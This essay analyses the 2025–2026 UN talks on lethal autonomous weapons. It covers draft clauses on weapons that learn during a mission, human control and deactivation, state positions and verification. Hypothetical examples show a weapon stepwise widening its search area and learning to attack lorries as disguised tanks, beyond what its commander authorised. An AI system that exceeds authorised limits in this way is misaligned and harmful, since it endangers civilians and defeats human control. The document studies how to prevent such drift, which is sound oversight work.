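Under the draft's clause on learning, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". This covers changes made through "real-time machine learning". The draft doesn't define mission parameters, but they presumably include the area, the duration and the types of target.

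The word "significantly" lets a drone make small adjustments, such as flying slightly outside its search area to avoid a storm. But the clause doesn't define who decides what is significant, or whether to compare each change with the previous setting or the original one. Suppose a weapon learns to widen its search radius by 1% at a time. No single step would seem significant, but after 35 steps the weapon would be searching twice the original area (1.01⁷⁰ ≈ 2, since area grows with the square of the radius). The clause would work better if changes were measured against what the commander originally authorised.

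The clause also covers the mission but not the learned policy, which may be a bigger gap. Suppose a commander tells a weapon to attack tanks in a certain valley until noon. If the weapon learns during the flight that vehicles covered in rubber are often disguised tanks, it may start to attack lorries carrying tyres. The valley, the deadline and the instruction to attack tanks are unchanged, so on a narrow reading the weapon has not modified anything the clause protects, even though it now attacks different things.

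Under another provision, which partly fills this gap, states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The change in the valley would count if "modification" includes changes the weapon makes to itself. But nobody can review a change mid-flight unless the weapon waits for the review, so the two provisions together are a reason to freeze the part of the software that recognises targets.

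| Provision in the December draft | Frozen weapon | Weapon retrained between missions | Weapon that learns during a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects must be foreseeable and limited | Tests help to show what to expect | Each version needs new tests | Tests soon go out of date, so the limits on its use matter more |
| No significant change to the mission without a person | Met, unless its fixed policy can alter the mission | Met if people approve each version and it can't alter the mission | Bars major changes to the mission, but perhaps not to what counts as a target |
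| Review of significant changes to targeting | Needed only if somebody modifies it | Needed for many updates | Needed, but hardly possible in flight |

By the group's last session, in August and September 2026, the clause allowed a change if a person had "executed or authorized" it. Israel objected and wanted to forbid only changes made "in a way that would violate IHL", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the debate. The Israeli delegate argued that software may lawfully update itself during an operation without human involvement, within limits that people have already set.

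Israel's objection is reasonable for small updates, since a person needn't approve every correction to a drone's steering. But Israel's wording would make the clause almost redundant, because a weapon's users already have to obey international humanitarian law. It would also delay the check, so an army might learn that a change was unlawful only after the weapon had attacked somebody. The group could have met the objection by stating that a person may authorise a defined range of changes in advance.

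The Chair tried to settle on a clearer threshold. According to the United Nations transcript, he told the group on 3 September that the revised draft used "material" throughout because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous. Buchan uses the same word for a change that makes a weapon new and so requires another legal review. Using one term for both purposes might help lawyers, but engineers still can't tell from it how large a change is material.

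### Control before the attack or during it

Delegates spent much of the last session debating whether to keep the earlier drafts' phrase "human judgement and control" or change it to "control and human judgment". Israel preferred the new wording because it thought the original could easily be read as requiring continuous human control of the weapon. Pakistan preferred the original because the new wording attaches "human" only to judgement, so a reader might think that a machine could control itself.

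The Chair proposed that people could exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the use would comply with international humanitarian law. This wording raised the question of whether a careful decision before launch is enough. Pakistan's delegate said that a state could then meet the requirement by deciding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if it had no way to restrain the weapon afterwards. He distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

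Ireland proposed that people must also "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" while the system operates. Singapore thought this impossible for air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds and nobody can intervene usefully. Norway replied that the wording didn't require constant control, only that people be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. It relied on the existing duty to take constant care to spare civilians, which can require a commander to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

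Norway's position seems right despite Singapore's example. Even if a ship's crew can't judge each missile, its captain can still turn off automatic fire when an airliner approaches. The view that a decision before launch is enough is harder to defend for a munition that searches for an hour, because a column of refugees could enter the area after 10 minutes. Under Ireland's wording, the army would need a way to stop the munition, or limits tight enough to make this very unlikely.

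The ICRC took a position between these two. It told the group that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in each attack. So it insisted on the limits to area, time and targets. Like Nigeria and Norway, it also wanted the text to restore a limit on the number of attacks. Norway's delegate said a weapon that needs new authorisation after a set number of attacks is more likely to keep doing what its commander intended. This limit is especially useful for a weapon that learns, because it caps the damage however badly the learning goes.

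Canada, Israel, South Korea and the United States treated the measures as options that states could choose from according to the circumstances. The ICRC said all of them were necessary, though their details would vary. A deactivation clause would have little effect if each army could decide that it didn't apply.

### The final report of September 2026

The group stopped the clock on the evening of 4 September and adopted its report by consensus early the next morning. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that nearly 130 countries had agreed on the text, which was not yet public. UNODA lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

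The Chair later summarised the report for a preparatory meeting of the Review Conference, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report defines the weapons, confirms that international humanitarian law applies, and requires "control and human judgment", in the word order that Israel wanted. It also includes measures for exercising that control and reducing risks throughout a weapon's life.

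Neither the Chair's summary nor Human Rights Watch's account of the report quotes the adopted clauses on learning and deactivation. The best evidence about the learning clause comes from Türkiye's delegate, who said a few hours before adoption that paragraph 36(d) doesn't rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has previously authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". So a clause on mission parameters was still in the text that evening. The evidence on deactivation is weaker. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, urged the group to keep the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon, and the organisation didn't later list it among the cuts. A government relying on either clause should take the exact wording from the official document.

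Türkiye's reading is reasonable for navigation. Self-protection is a harder case, because a drone can protect itself by turning away or by shooting at whatever seems to threaten it. If a weapon learns which things threaten it and may fire on them, it has in effect learned to choose new targets. A commander who authorises self-protection should specify whether that includes using force.

Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text at the end. The final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, or ethical considerations. In August, the ICRC had asked governments to keep the first four. It argued that these four, together with the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, put the rule against indiscriminate attacks into practice.

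Neural networks would have found those four requirements particularly hard to meet, because even thorough testing doesn't show why a network made a particular attack. According to the Chair, the final text does require that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances. A frozen network with a good test record could meet that standard, but might have failed one that required its makers to explain how it works. Because the text no longer refers to design, it also puts less pressure on developers to build in control from the start, when a faulty reward is easiest to correct.

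Human Rights Watch also says that the report narrows its scope from all international law to international humanitarian law alone. The Chair described the scope slightly more broadly, as "international law applicable in armed conflict", which resembles wording the United States had proposed. Norway's delegate understood the American wording to include human rights law as far as it applies in war. Human Rights Watch and the Chair may both be right, but about different paragraphs of the report.

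The Chair himself removed another provision, a paragraph in the December draft under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they couldn't use lawfully. Some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and the Chair feared that "should" would weaken duties states already had. He left the matter for later negotiations, a decision Austria and Brazil regretted.

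### Two more years

The Review Conference, a meeting of all the convention's parties, opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed that it launch negotiations on new rules. Support had grown quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported a joint statement by 42 states in September 2025. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate by August 2026. By that September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the convention, which could take part in its decisions.

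Seventy of the convention's 128 parties are a majority, but the convention decides by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result.

CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that early on 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The expert group will develop it and recommend its legal form. That could be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

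The new mandate is a modest advance because the group will now develop an instrument, after previously writing only elements for a possible future one. But a government that opposes a treaty can spend two years improving the text and then refuse to make it binding. Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. It urged governments to act on a resolution that 163 states had supported in October in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, so one objection can't block its resolutions. States that want a treaty could also negotiate one outside the convention, as they did for anti-personnel mines in the 1990s. That treaty could be stricter,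 but it would bind only the states that joined, and the countries with the most advanced weapons might stay out.

### Why governments disagree

The governments that resist a treaty mostly argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons offered large advantages in complying with international humanitarian law. It supports human control but wants each state to choose the form. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. Neither position rules out a weapon that people control only through decisions made before launch.

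The United States wanted the Geneva text to recognise such earlier decisions as a form of control. It also wanted states to judge the circumstances in good faith, on information reasonably available at the time. This fits the Pentagon's directive, which requires "appropriate" human judgement but does not require a person to approve each attack. CNA attributes American and Russian resistance to a wish to develop the technology with fewer restrictions. The United States could have that motive and also believe its legal argument.

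Türkiye supported the final report on the understanding that it creates no new obligations, and said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the treaty that contains Article 36, so it did not want to accept the protocol's duties indirectly. It also insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

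China's position is harder to classify. In September it supported further rules under the convention and a mandate that all parties could accept. In a 2022 paper to the expert group, it proposed calling a weapon unacceptable if it was lethal, fully autonomous with no human intervention throughout its task, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate in its effects and capable of evolving by itself. China defined evolution as learning that expands a weapon's functions beyond what people expect.

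China's proposal lists five features of unacceptable autonomous weapons, including uncontrolled evolution through learning and the impossibility of termination. The natural reading is that a weapon must have all five to be banned. If so, a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch to a weapon that rewrites its own rules. The proposal would be far stronger if either of these two features were enough to ban a weapon.

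Austria, which wants a treaty, told the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and that another round of talks without a definite aim wouldn't resolve the disputes. Pope Leo XIV and many humanitarian groups want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate easily. According to ABC Color, the ICRC said the danger had become more acute during 2026, as it became clear that AI systems could act beyond the control of the people who develop, test or use them. The ICRC wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

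Existing law clearly prohibits directing a weapon at civilians, whether or not the weapon learned to attack them. The law is much less clear about how far a weapon may change before it needs another review, as the disagreement among Buchan, McFarland and Assaad shows. This uncertainty is the strongest reason for a specific rule on learning. A treaty that relied on undefined words such as "material" would leave much of the uncertainty in place, but it would at least require governments to set a threshold and defend it.

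### Declarations that don't bind

Some governments have made commitments outside the convention. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states, not including China or Russia, had endorsed by late 2024. The declaration covers military AI in general and has no legal force. Under it, endorsing states should be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If a system keeps learning, they should check, for example by monitoring it, that its critical safety features have not deteriorated.

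That guidance on learning is in one respect more practical than the clause in the December draft, because it covers what learning has damaged as well as whether the mission has changed. But it lets a state keep a learning weapon in service while monitoring the effects, and the monitoring may reveal a problem too late for the first victims.

A series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, has produced similar commitments. The United States and China both endorsed the outcome of the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The summits can spread good practice among willing governments, but support from the two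 largest military powers has weakened.

### What the texts would require of a better machine

Under the December draft, the useful question is whether the people responsible can anticipate and limit what a weapon will do in a particular place. None of the draft's provisions depends on whether the weapon outperforms people, so a weapon with a good record would still be subject to limits on area and duration, and one with a worse record than a soldier's wouldn't automatically be unlawful.

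The frozen system on the farm roads made half as many wrongful attacks as soldiers. The December draft would still have discouraged its use, because it called for states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objects, and this system attacks people. By August 2026, the draft no longer included that restriction. An army could then use the system where its test results applied, if someone assessed the legal obligations and set limits.

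The December draft would make a human veto optional in many cases. It wouldn't require an operator to watch each attack if the weapon could shut itself down and a commander could keep its effects lawful by limiting where and when it operated. If those limits weren't enough, the commander would need a person able to intervene in time, or a different weapon. People who think only a person should decide to kill would find this far too permissive. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy might find it sensible, though the draft gives no way to compare the attacks a veto would rightly stop with those it would wrongly stop.

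If the same system learned during its mission, better average performance would help even less. Suppose it cut its wrongful attacks from 10 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 over a month, but nobody could predict which new mistakes it would make the next day. The commander would still have no reliable way to anticipate its next attack. She could comply by stopping the learning, testing the improved version and putting it back into service.

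### Could anyone check?

The December draft does not provide for inspections. It encourages states to exchange information about their legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It also requires them to have internal procedures for investigating incidents. Outsiders would depend almost entirely on what each government chose to disclose.

Inspectors could check whether a drone has a radio receiver, or watch an operator order it to break off an attack. But a successful demonstration wouldn't show that the order works through jamming, or that the army uses the same software in war. Limits on learning are even harder to inspect, because a drone with a frozen policy can look identical to one that rewrites its policy in flight.

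A digital fingerprint of the software could help with this. Before fielding a weapon, a state could give a trusted body the fingerprint of the approved version without sharing the code. If investigators later recovered an intact drone, they could calculate the fingerprint of its software and compare the two. A match would be good evidence that the policy hadn't changed, as long as the fingerprint covered all the values that learning can adjust. A mismatch would show that something had changed, but not how the change affected the weapon's behavior.

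This would work only for weapons that survive, and a government could refuse to hand over a drone that came back. An unchanged fingerprint also wouldn't prove that the approved version was safe or that an operator had enough time to stop it. Investigators would need test results and attack logs to check those points, and Türkiye's statement on source code and training data suggests that governments would probably be reluctant to share them.

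Rules can still influence governments that nobody inspects. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no verification system, but it gives military lawyers a clear reason to reject such a weapon. Breaches of a rule on human control may be harder to detect, however. Doctors can report the distinctive injury that a blinding laser causes, whereas an autonomous drone can leave the same crater as one whose operator approved the strike. A future protocol could reduce this difficulty by requiring each state to log every attack and record who authorised the mission. Without such a requirement, an army accused of breaking the rules might have no evidence to provide.
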